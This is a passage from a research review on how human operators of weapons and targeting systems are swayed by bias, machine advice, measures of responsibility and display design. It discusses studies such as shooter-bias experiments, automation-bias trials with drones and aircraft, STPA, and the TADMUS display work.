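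Johnson and colleagues found that untrained civilians shot Black targets more often, whereas police officers' decisions showed no racial bias. They also used a drift diffusion model to try to work out how race affects the decision. In this model, a person starts somewhere between "shoot" and "don't shoot", takes in noisy evidence that pushes them one way or the other, and responds when they reach a threshold. Race could change the starting point, a leaning present before the object is visible. It could also change how strongly the evidence pushes, so that the same phone looks more like a gun in a Black man's hand. The model can separate these possibilities because it uses response times as well as choices.

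Race changed how the civilians took in the evidence, but in the officers it changed only their initial leaning towards firing, and not enough to affect what they did. The difference matters to a designer because a sharper picture might help someone who misreads the object but would do less for someone who leaned towards firing before the picture appeared. The bias disappeared in both groups when participants learned the target's race in advance, whereas early information had misled Taylor's officers.

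Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025) summarises a later, large study of 659 Milwaukee police officers in a more realistic simulator. The officers were about 1.5 times as likely to shoot an unarmed Black suspect by mistake as an unarmed white one, but only in ambiguous scenes where the suspect was not antagonistic. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from roughly 1.0 to 2.0, so the data barely rule out no difference. The modelling attributed the effect to how officers took in the evidence and not to a general leaning, whereas three of the same researchers had found the reverse in officers in 2018.

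Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the team, wrote that summary with the help of ChatGPT. He accepts the Milwaukee result but objects to what the researchers left out of their earlier work. He says they collected the Milwaukee data in 2017, two years before two of them published a since-retracted article that denied any anti-Black disparity in police shootings.

Other evidence from police is consistent with this but not conclusive. University of Toronto Mississauga's *New study explores racial bias in Canadian policing* reports that Canadian officers made more shooting errors in scenarios with Black suspects, which the university says "may reflect" bias. James, James and Vila (2016) cite an analysis of real shootings in Philadelphia, which found that shootings of unarmed people more often resulted from an officer misjudging an object or movement when the person shot was Black. Records of real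 shootings cannot separate the effect of race from other differences between the encounters.

Practice seems to help people judge the object, but workload may cancel the benefit. University of Colorado Boulder (2021) describes an experiment in which undergraduates practised the shooting game and then played it under mental load. As the load rose, the advantage of practice disappeared, and the practised students showed as much racial bias in their accuracy as novices did. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with police. If trained operators respond the same way, a test in a quiet room will overstate how well they judge targets while following several radio channels.

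Biased operators would also be hard to screen out. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, note that scores on the shooting game often agree poorly with scores on two other common measures of the same stereotypes. An officer could therefore look unbiased on one measure and biased on another.

These studies provide good evidence that race can affect a decision to shoot, especially when the scene is ambiguous, but only weak evidence that it does so in every trained officer. None of them used a drone's camera. A drone operator may see little of a person's skin but much of their clothing and surroundings. Johnson and colleagues list both among the things that have altered racial bias in laboratory games, although the findings on neighbourhoods conflict.

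### A robot that disagreed at random

The dispatcher in Taylor's experiment spoke before officers had seen anything. A decision-support system may instead contradict an operator who has already formed a view. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such contradiction in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The 135 participants in Experiment 1 were undergraduates, mostly women, who took part for course credit. The researchers told participants they were directing a drone over 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

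At each place, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. A tick over a photograph meant enemies and a tilde meant allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence in the answer. Next, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed. It had told the participant that it could process such images but could make mistakes. In fact it could not process images, and it disagreed in half the trials whatever the right answer was. The participant then answered again, heard the robot agree or disagree once more, and either fired a missile or withdrew.

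When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and 61.9 per cent of their decisions to fire or withdraw went against their original identification. When it agreed, they kept 98.8 per cent of their answers. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared as a projection made no difference.

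There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted someone who was right, which was in about 72 per cent of its disagreements. A participant who ignored it would have stayed at about 72 per cent accuracy, and one who always obeyed it would have dropped to about 28 per cent. If first answers were as accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed as in the rest, the published averages imply that participants gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they still had some sense of when they had made a mistake. People who kept their answers had also been more confident at first than those who changed them, at 66 out of 100 compared with 49.

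Experiment 2 used the same task online with 423 American adults (average age 42). The researchers compared the humanoid with a talking machine and with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Across all three, when the machine disagreed, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications and 66.7 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Participants changed their minds almost as often with the text box (65.1 per cent) as with the humanoid (67.9 per cent), so designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine look less human.

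The same arithmetic implies that participants in Experiment 2 gave up about 70 per cent of their right answers and 62 per cent of their wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to give up right answers. First answers may have been more accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed. Otherwise, the averages are hard to reconcile with the statistical model.

Holbrook and colleagues think participants changed their minds because they believed the robot was competent, not simply because they deferred to authority, as people did in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. In both experiments, those who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their minds more often.

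Whether this amounts to overtrust depends on what the participants could have known. Their average confidence was about 55 out of 100, and it is reasonable for someone that unsure to follow an adviser who seems better at the task. The researchers never told them which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot's advice was useless, though they might have become suspicious because it disagreed half the time. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine.

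Holbrook and colleagues write that the task "bears no resemblance" to military procedures for detecting threats. Participants had to remember a symbol, whereas an analyst interprets a scene and can usually look at the image again, request another sensor, check a database or ask a colleague. Analysts also have rules about when an attack is allowed, and may have seen the software make mistakes. These differences might make them harder to sway, while stress and time pressure might make them easier to sway. The 58 and 67 per cent are therefore not estimates of how often soldiers would attack the wrong people on bad advice. The experiments do show that an unproven machine can sway people who are unsure and cannot check. The machine's advice had less effect on participants who had first identified civilians than on those who had first identified enemies, which suggests that people resist advice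 to kill more than advice to hold fire.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

When people can check advice against a picture, they change their answers less often. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had either seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

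In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, which participants could accept or reject. The researchers presented this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

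People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI depended on their background in AI, which was scored by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for people with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

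The high end of that curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that reached roughly 0.9, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A bigger difficulty is that the curve doesn't separate people who relied too much on the machine from people who were right to switch. About half of the advice was right, so someone who switched often may have been correcting errors. Such errors were common, as participants had on average identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, which is barely better than guessing.

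### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and looked at errors as well as switching. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the main results for both groups and what each percentage is a share of.

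| Result | Public | Cadets | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% | Practice rounds |
| Changed their answer, from the paper's tables | 23% | 14% | 6,254 and 2,072 rounds with advice |
| Changed their answer, from the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% | Not stated |
| The same, for a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% | Not stated |
| The same, for an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% | Not stated |
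| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | 1,592 and 516 easy rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted by a statistical model | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |

The paper gives conflicting switching rates in its text and its tables. Including the rounds without advice, where nobody could switch, would lower the tables' rates only to about 20 and 12 per cent, still above those in the text. The text's rates are close to half of the tables', so they may count only some of the switches, but the paper doesn't explain them. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public did, so that comparison is fairly reliable, but the absolute rates in the text are not.

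The cadets switched nearly twice as often when a single sentence described the adviser as well tested, while the public hardly responded to the difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, meaning that it follows the evidence about an adviser's reliability. But the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random. Outside a laboratory, a testing record is a good reason to trust a system. In this experiment, the description gave the cadets no real information about accuracy and still influenced them, so designers should treat such a label as an influence in its own right.

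The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent error rates are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and following it could not cause a mistake. Among easy rounds with wrong advice, the rates are about twice as high (last row of the table). Even those rates understate the danger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If the practice scores are a fair guide, the public began with the right answer about half the time and the cadets about three quarters of the time, so wrong advice would have overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers and a ninth of the cadets'.

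Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The counts do not support this conclusion, because the rejections must include many rounds in which cadets already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The AI gave the cadets correct advice in about 258 of the 516 easy rounds, and Kahn and colleagues counted 229 rejections. Cadets who could identify three quarters of the practice aircraft cannot have started out wrong in nearly all of those 258 rounds.

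The gap between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice looks real, but its cause is uncertain. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and chatbots such as ChatGPT came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first argument is sound, but the second is an assumption, and it fits badly with Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people's use of the advice varies with their background in AI. The cadets scored 0.41 on background in AI and the public 0.25, and Kahn and colleagues accept that some of this difference comes from the later date.

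The groups differed in other ways too. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the comparison group. The statistical model adjusts for sex, age, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI, but it cannot separate the effect of attending West Point from the effect of taking the survey in 2025, because every cadet took it that year. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Surveying cadets and young civilians at the same time would at least remove the difference in dates.

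The design also leaves out half of automation bias, because participants had no chance to miss something that the machine had failed to flag.

### Machine advice compared with human advice

In the West Point experiment, advice from an AI had about the same effect as advice from a person. According to the paper's text, cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of cases after advice from the AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from the human analyst. For the public, the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither group's difference was statistically significant.

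*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) came to a similar result with 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months. The assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in command-and-control exercises. It was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets faced an imaginary wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose once alone, again after their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, and a third time after the assistant advised them to minimise civilian deaths.

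After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person changed their choices, or 48 per cent overall. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original choice. The choice had no correct answer, so these changes are not automation bias in the strict sense. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference between the advisers. Every cadet received advice, always in the same order, so some may have changed their minds just because the researchers asked again.

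If machine and human advice influence operators in similar ways, a display that warns them only about the software would leave out much of the problem. At Uruzgan, for example, the misleading reports came from people, not an algorithm.

### Operators who deploy autonomous weapons

Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, searched Scopus, ProQuest and Web of Science for research on people who decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons. They screened 642 publications for this scoping review, which maps the existing studies on a subject. None directly examined how operators in the field make that decision, and most dealt with the governance, design or development of the weapons. The review lists gaps in research on organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands.

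Classified trials would not normally appear in those databases, so armed forces may know more than the review found. The review came out in September 2025, before both cadet studies. Neither study would have changed its count, because the West Point cadets identified pictures of aircraft in a survey and the cadets with the robot chose between imaginary deaths.

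## How can designers find and measure these influences?

Because there is little research on operators of autonomous weapons, designers have to find out for themselves which influences matter in the system they are building. They can interview people about past decisions, map the actions the work allows, or search the chain of decisions for points where an approval would be dangerous. These methods identify possible influences, but designers have to count decisions to learn how strongly each one sways people.

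### Interviews about past decisions

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for studying how experienced people make difficult decisions. One of them, the critical decision method, is an interview about a real incident. The interviewee tells the story and builds a timeline with the interviewer. The interviewer then returns to each decision and asks what they noticed, what they expected and what else they considered. An interviewer might ask the drone crew at Uruzgan when they stopped thinking of the figures as children, and what they had heard just before.

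*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes further questions for military teams that include AI. Interviewers would ask operators when they felt responsible, what affected that feeling, and whether they felt free and able to decide. The interviews would test the paper's hypothesis that people may feel less responsible when they defer to automation.

Interviews uncover only what people noticed and still remember. The *Vincennes* tapes showed how wrong memory can be, so interviewers need recordings to check people's accounts against. Even with recordings, they will miss some influences, because an officer who never noticed that a man's race made his phone look like a gun cannot report it.

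People can't recall decisions made with a system that doesn't exist yet. Lynch (2025) had this problem in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams for the operation of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which studied uncrewed ships that people would supervise from remote control centres. She combined interviews with error prediction, in which an analyst breaks a task into steps and works out what an operator could get wrong at each one. She also compared what a drone's operators did before it crashed with what they were supposed to do. These methods gave her design principles before the ships had operators, but predicted errors remain educated guesses until someone tests a prototype.

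### Mapping what the work allows

Cognitive work analysis starts with the work itself rather than with what any particular person did. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed it for places such as nuclear control rooms, where operators may face situations that no designer foresaw. The analyst maps the system's purposes, the values that limit how people may pursue them, the functions that serve those purposes, and the equipment that performs those functions. Later stages cover the tasks, the possible ways of doing them, who does what, and the skills those people need.

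In the invented truck strike, the purpose might be to protect a town from rockets, and the values include sparing civilians and obeying the law. To spare civilians, someone has to know what the nearby buildings are, and that knowledge depends on a database and whoever updates it. A map of these dependencies might have exposed the missing database link reported at Minab, and a map of roles might have shown how indirectly the image analysts' doubts reached the commander at Uruzgan.

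The method is good at finding missing links but gives little indication of whether people will use the links they have. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the captain's adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him.

### STPA on one strike approval

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or software, gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of the situation. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that this model may be wrong, and that STPA covers errors of human judgement and organisational causes as well as broken parts. A weapon system can therefore kill the wrong people even when every component works as designed.

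*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the four steps in the STPA handbook. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the invented strike |
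|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The commander doesn't call off the attack after a child walks into view |
| Someone takes it when it is harmful | The commander approves an attack on a truck carrying a drainpipe |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The commander approves before the check for civilians is complete |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval stays in force after a different truck has parked at the compound |

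*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives a welfare example similar to the example of the child in the table. A caseworker can overturn a wrong recommendation but fails to, perhaps because of automation bias, and a citizen loses their benefits. The analysis thus treats a person's misplaced trust in the same way as a missing signal.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe action in five parts: who acts, the kind of action or inaction, the command it concerns, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. In the drainpipe example, the commander gives approval while the truck is carrying a drainpipe, and this exposes civilians to a missile.

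The analyst then looks for a false belief that would make the approval seem sensible. For example, the commander might count the source's report twice, as in the earlier calculation, believing that it is separate from the analyst's estimate. The screen shows "launcher, 80 per cent" without listing what went into that figure, so the commander can't tell that it already includes the report.

The screen must therefore list, beside every estimate, the reports it already includes and mark any that the commander has also opened separately. Designers can test this display by giving commanders pairs of cases that differ only in whether the estimate already includes a report they then read. If the display works, commanders should raise their own estimate after reading the report only when it is new evidence.

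If the commander knew about the double counting but approved anyway because a superior was impatient, listing the reports wouldn't help, and the remedy might instead be a rule about who can set a deadline. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) includes an optional last step in which analysts decide which of the resulting requirements are realistic.

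STPA doesn't show how often any of these scenarios would happen, and a team could write hundreds of them given enough time. The results also depend on what the team counts as a loss. For example, never approving a strike looks perfectly safe if the team lists only civilian deaths from strikes, but withholding approval can be unsafe if the team also lists the people the rockets would kill.

### Accuracy and readiness to say "armed"

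An influence can make people worse at telling armed from unarmed, or it can make them readier to say "armed" whatever they see. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of armed people whom operators correctly call armed, and F the share of unarmed people whom they wrongly call armed. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. Then:

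d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d' means better discrimination. A c of zero means operators favor neither answer, and a negative c means they favor "armed".

In an invented example, operators judge 100 people, 10 of whom are armed, first without a warning and then after hearing that the group may be armed.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.42 |
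| d' | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| c | 0 | −0.64 |
| Armed people called armed, out of 10 | 8 | about 9 |
| Unarmed people called armed, out of 90 | 18 | about 38 |

The warning has lowered the amount of evidence operators need before they label someone as armed (c), so they find about one more armed person and wrongly label about twenty more unarmed people. It has not affected how well they tell the two groups apart (d'). A sharper camera could raise d', but it wouldn't by itself undo the shift in c.

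Designers need both rates to calculate either number. Taylor's dispatcher experiment gives only F, because every man in it held a phone. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for armed and unarmed people, and they don't work if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, which often happens in small trials.

### When a warning justifies the shift

Operators should need less evidence after a warning if the warning is informative. The rule for the best threshold, as Douer and Meyer (2019) give it in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, multiplies two ratios:

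β = [(1 − P) / P] × [cost of a false "armed" / cost of a missed gun]

P is the probability, before the operator looks, that a person is armed. Both costs are measured relative to a correct answer. The operator should say "armed" only if the evidence is at least β times as likely when the person is armed as when they are not. β is related to the other two measures by ln β = c × d'.

In the example, β falls from 1 to about 0.34 after the warning, so operators now act on evidence about 2.9 times weaker. If their first threshold was right and each kind of mistake is as serious as before, the shift is justified only if the warning multiplies the odds that a person is armed by 2.9, which would raise the chance from one in ten to about one in four. The warning would have to come nearly three times as often for armed people as for unarmed people. But there were still only 10 armed people in the example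 after the warning, so it was uninformative and didn't justify the extra false calls.

The starting threshold also contains a value judgement. With one person in ten armed, a β of 1 is best only if missing a gun is nine times as bad as wrongly calling someone armed. That may be reasonable if an "armed" call leads to another look, but it is much harder to defend if the call leads someone to fire.

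### Responsibility as a share of uncertainty

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how much a person adds to decisions made with a machine. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, defines human responsibility as the share of the uncertainty in the outcome that remains once the machine's information, analysis and chosen action are known. They mean causal responsibility, not moral blame or legal liability.

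They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is a different quantity from the H in signal detection. A yes/no outcome has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely, and zero if the answer is certain. If Y is the machine's advice and X is what the person does, the measure is:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the person's action once the advice is known. (Two of the later papers print the last term in the brackets as H(X), which is a slip.)

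If the machine advises "yes" half the time and the operator agrees with 90 per cent of its advice, whether yes or no, the operator's share is about 0.47. At 99 per cent agreement, it drops to about 0.08. Ten disagreements in a hundred give the operator a share well above 0.10 because nobody could have predicted from the advice when the operator would disagree.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects and involves a person in the decision to engage. They assumed that the person is perfectly rational and uses evidence independent of the machine's. In their main example, the person's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine's d' is more than twice the person's. They conclude that policies of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading, since a person may make the final decision but contribute almost nothing to it.

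They also find that being in the loop and being on the loop can produce the same share. This result holds only because the model leaves out time, which matters a great deal to an operator with ten seconds to veto. The weapon example also leaves out stress, workload and experience, so it gives a baseline for measuring contextual influences but cannot predict them.

### How responsible people feel

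Douer and Meyer tested the model's predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv, most of them from the engineering faculty. The students played factory inspectors who judged from a rectangle's height whether an item was faulty, while a red or green light showed whether a machine had classified it as faulty. The researchers made the rectangles either hard or easy to tell apart. Every student worked with a weak machine, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent.

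In a second experiment, 30 students worked with two strong machines and rectangles that were hard to classify. One machine was heavily biased towards red, so it caught nearly every faulty item but also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones.

| Task and machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, strong machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
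| Easy task, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, strong machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, strong machine (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, strong machine that leaned towards red | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the pattern well but badly underestimated how much students with a hard task and a strong machine would rely on themselves. Together, these students and the machine had a d' of 2.0 in both experiments, while the machine alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by always following it. This is algorithm aversion, and the researchers could identify it because they knew the right answers.

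Students felt less responsible when the machine was better. The statistical analysis suggests that their sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. If so, an operator who overrates a targeting system may feel less responsible than they should.

Douer and Meyer also conclude that people judged their own contribution quite accurately, but the second experiment is weak evidence for that. They report that measured and felt responsibility were identical after rescaling. However, the experiment had only two averages of each kind, and any two pairs of numbers rescaled to the same mean and spread will match if both rise or both fall.

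Other people may hold an operator responsible even when the model puts his responsibility at zero. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli dairy where an alarm signals that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About one alarm in 4,000 is false, and cleaning a full tank ruins the milk. The researchers calculated that the operator should always obey the alarm, so his responsibility was zero. When they described a case in which obeying it had ruined a tank of milk, a control-room operator thought the worker in that case bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor and two senior managers held him fully responsible.

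Only five employees took part. The supervisor also reasonably objected that the operator could have called him, who in the story had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation included the option of climbing up to look into the tank, but not of asking a colleague.

The zero also depends on the cost of mistakes. Wrongly cleaning a full tank cost about 5,000 shekels, roughly seven times the 750 shekels for a needless check. With the same alarm, an operator who suspected an error should start checking once a wrong action cost about 440 times as much as a needless check. For a commander weighing civilian lives against a 15-minute delay, the ratio could easily be higher than that.

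*Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing an intelligent system and found that the number of actions they could select on the screen significantly affected how responsible they felt, how accurate they were and how long they took.

### Why agreement does not prove deference

Two accurate judges will usually agree even if neither knows what the other decided. Suppose an operator and a machine are each right 95 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and face equal numbers of armed and unarmed people. They will agree in 90.5 per cent of cases, and Douer and Meyer's formula will give the operator a share of about 0.45, even if the operator never looked at the machine's advice. An operator who had no opinion and copied the machine nine times out of ten would get almost the same share.

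Bad judgement can also score well on this measure. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, because the machine's advice doesn't help predict the decision. An operator who always does the opposite of the machine's recommendation scores 0.

To detect deference, researchers have to find out what the operator would have done without the advice. They can record an answer before the advice appears, as Holbrook and colleagues did, or withhold the advice in randomly chosen trials. Giving random advice, as Holbrook's robot did, also rules out the possibility that the operator and the machine agree because they relied on the same evidence. Random advice would be unsafe in a real operation, but it is practical in a simulator.

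### Which measures could run live

A live system can count what operators do, but usually can't know whether they are right.

| Measure | What it needs | When designers could use it |
|---|---|---|
| How often operators say "armed" | Their answers | Live |
| How often they change an answer after advice | Answers before and after the advice | Live |
| Douer and Meyer's share | Advice and actions over many similar decisions | Live, as a running average |
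| d' and c | The truth about everyone they judged | Afterwards, or in a simulator |
| How reasonable one past decision was | What the operator knew, and the value of each outcome | In an inquiry |

In the warning example, a live count would show "armed" calls rising from 26 to about 47 per 100 people. That would be a good reason to ask what changed, but the count alone can't show that anything is wrong, because calls should also rise when more people really are armed.

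A running average of the human share has other problems. Douer and Meyer warn that their measure assumes stable behaviour and doesn't directly apply while people are learning or getting tired, yet fatigue is one of the influences designers most want to detect. Disagreements may also be rare. If an operator disagrees with 1 per cent of the advice in the long run, more than a third of runs of 100 decisions will contain no disagreement, and the estimated share for those runs will be zero. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on their score. This could help operators notice that they have stopped contributing, but if commanders made the score a target, operators could raise it by disagreeing at random.

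Designers can calculate d' and c only if they know the correct answer in each case, which they rarely do in war. Investigators may learn who died in a strike, but they seldom learn whether the people operators chose not to strike were armed. Trials that use recorded footage with known answers avoid this problem, but the operators know that nobody will die.

The running average also can't be used to investigate a single strike, because one decision has no distribution to measure. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for single decisions. One compares the operator's estimate of the situation with the estimate that the machine's information alone would have supported and the estimate that the operator's own information alone would have supported. The score is 0 if the operator's estimate matches the first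 and 1 if it matches the second. Investigators rarely know what probabilities someone had in mind, so the calculation uses what an ideal reasoner would have concluded.

The other measure scores how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew. The best available action scores 1, and the score falls exponentially as the chosen action's expected value drops further below the best action's. An action that is worse by one unit scores 0.37, and an action that is worse by ten units scores about 0.00005. The operator's score therefore depends largely on how many units someone has decided a civilian life is worth.

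## Can displays expose assumptions and missing evidence?

Displays partly determine what operators know when they decide. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It studied how pressure distorts decisions in a ship's combat centre and whether a better display could help. Experienced naval officers tested the prototype display, whereas many later experiments on displays have used students or people recruited online.

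### The errors that TADMUS set out to prevent

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the programme to two disasters with opposite causes. The captain of the *Vincennes* fired on a harmless aircraft. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* had not fired on an Iraqi aircraft he thought was harmless, and 37 of his crew died (the paper gives 27). A display that only made officers slower to fire would have made the first kind of disaster less likely but the second more likely.

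Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) began by watching officers use the Navy's existing equipment in simulated encounters. Their paper, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reports that officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. These errors closely resemble the ones Fogarty described on the *Vincennes*. Hindsight is a less likely explanation for these findings, because the researchers were observing simulations rather than reconstructing a disaster.

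A single reading rarely shows whether an aircraft is a threat. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was in that range when the captain of the *Vincennes* fired, so he could have learned little from its altitude alone and more from its steady climb.

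### What the prototype showed

The prototype was for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who works with the captain on threats and responses. One panel, the track history, plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. It showed the aircraft's past path, so an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier readings. It also showed the ranges at which each side could hit the other. A version that the team refined after the tests also had an arrow showing whether the altitude was rising or falling, much as Crowe had wanted.

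Another panel, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat, the missing information, and what an officer would have to assume to accept the assessment. For Flight 655, Fogarty's findings would produce roughly the following list.

| Entry | Flight 655 as a threat |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | It is flying towards the ship, has not answered warnings, and an operator has reported a military code |
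| Evidence against | It is climbing, it is answering with a code any aircraft may use, and an airliner was due from the same airfield |
| Assumptions | The military code came from this aircraft, and the pilot heard the warnings |
| Missing | Nobody has seen the aircraft |

An officer who doubts an assumption can try to check it. For example, Morrison and colleagues describe a track that is a threat only if it is carrying a weapon, and suggest sending a friendly aircraft to look. On the *Vincennes*, the assumption about the military code would have been the most useful entry, because someone could have checked which part of the sky the equipment was querying.

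But the software could list only what its designers had anticipated. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the panel relied on a fixed set of possible conclusions, with each piece of data pointing to one of them. Few designers would have thought to include the assumption that nobody had reused the track number.

Hutchins and colleagues also distinguish status displays, which describe the situation, from command displays, which recommend an action without giving reasons. They chose mainly status displays and let officers call up the raw data, because people who tried earlier versions had wanted to see it before deciding to engage. But the prototype also assessed whether a track was a threat, and a wrong assessment could have misled officers. Testers asked for a way to override these assessments.

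### Tests with naval officers

Eight expert teams each worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype added to their normal displays and two without. At set times, the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not clearly more late on, when the dangerous contacts may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less effort clarifying speeds, altitudes and identities with one another.

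This is good evidence that the officers understood the situation better, but weaker evidence that they would have avoided shooting down an airliner. The researchers reported how many critical contacts the officers picked out, but not how many harmless ones they mistook for critical. Teams with the prototype did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more with radar, so the prototype probably didn't just make them more aggressive. The researchers did not measure confirmation bias directly, and they lacked the resources to test each panel separately.

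Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the prototype 66 per cent of the time, but mostly to its upper half, which held the track history and other panels for quick judgements. The list of evidence and assumptions was in the lower half. Officers said the list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. The claim that the list makes attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft less likely depends on those opinions. Officers also found panels made up mostly of text harder to use.

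### Evidence laid out as a picture

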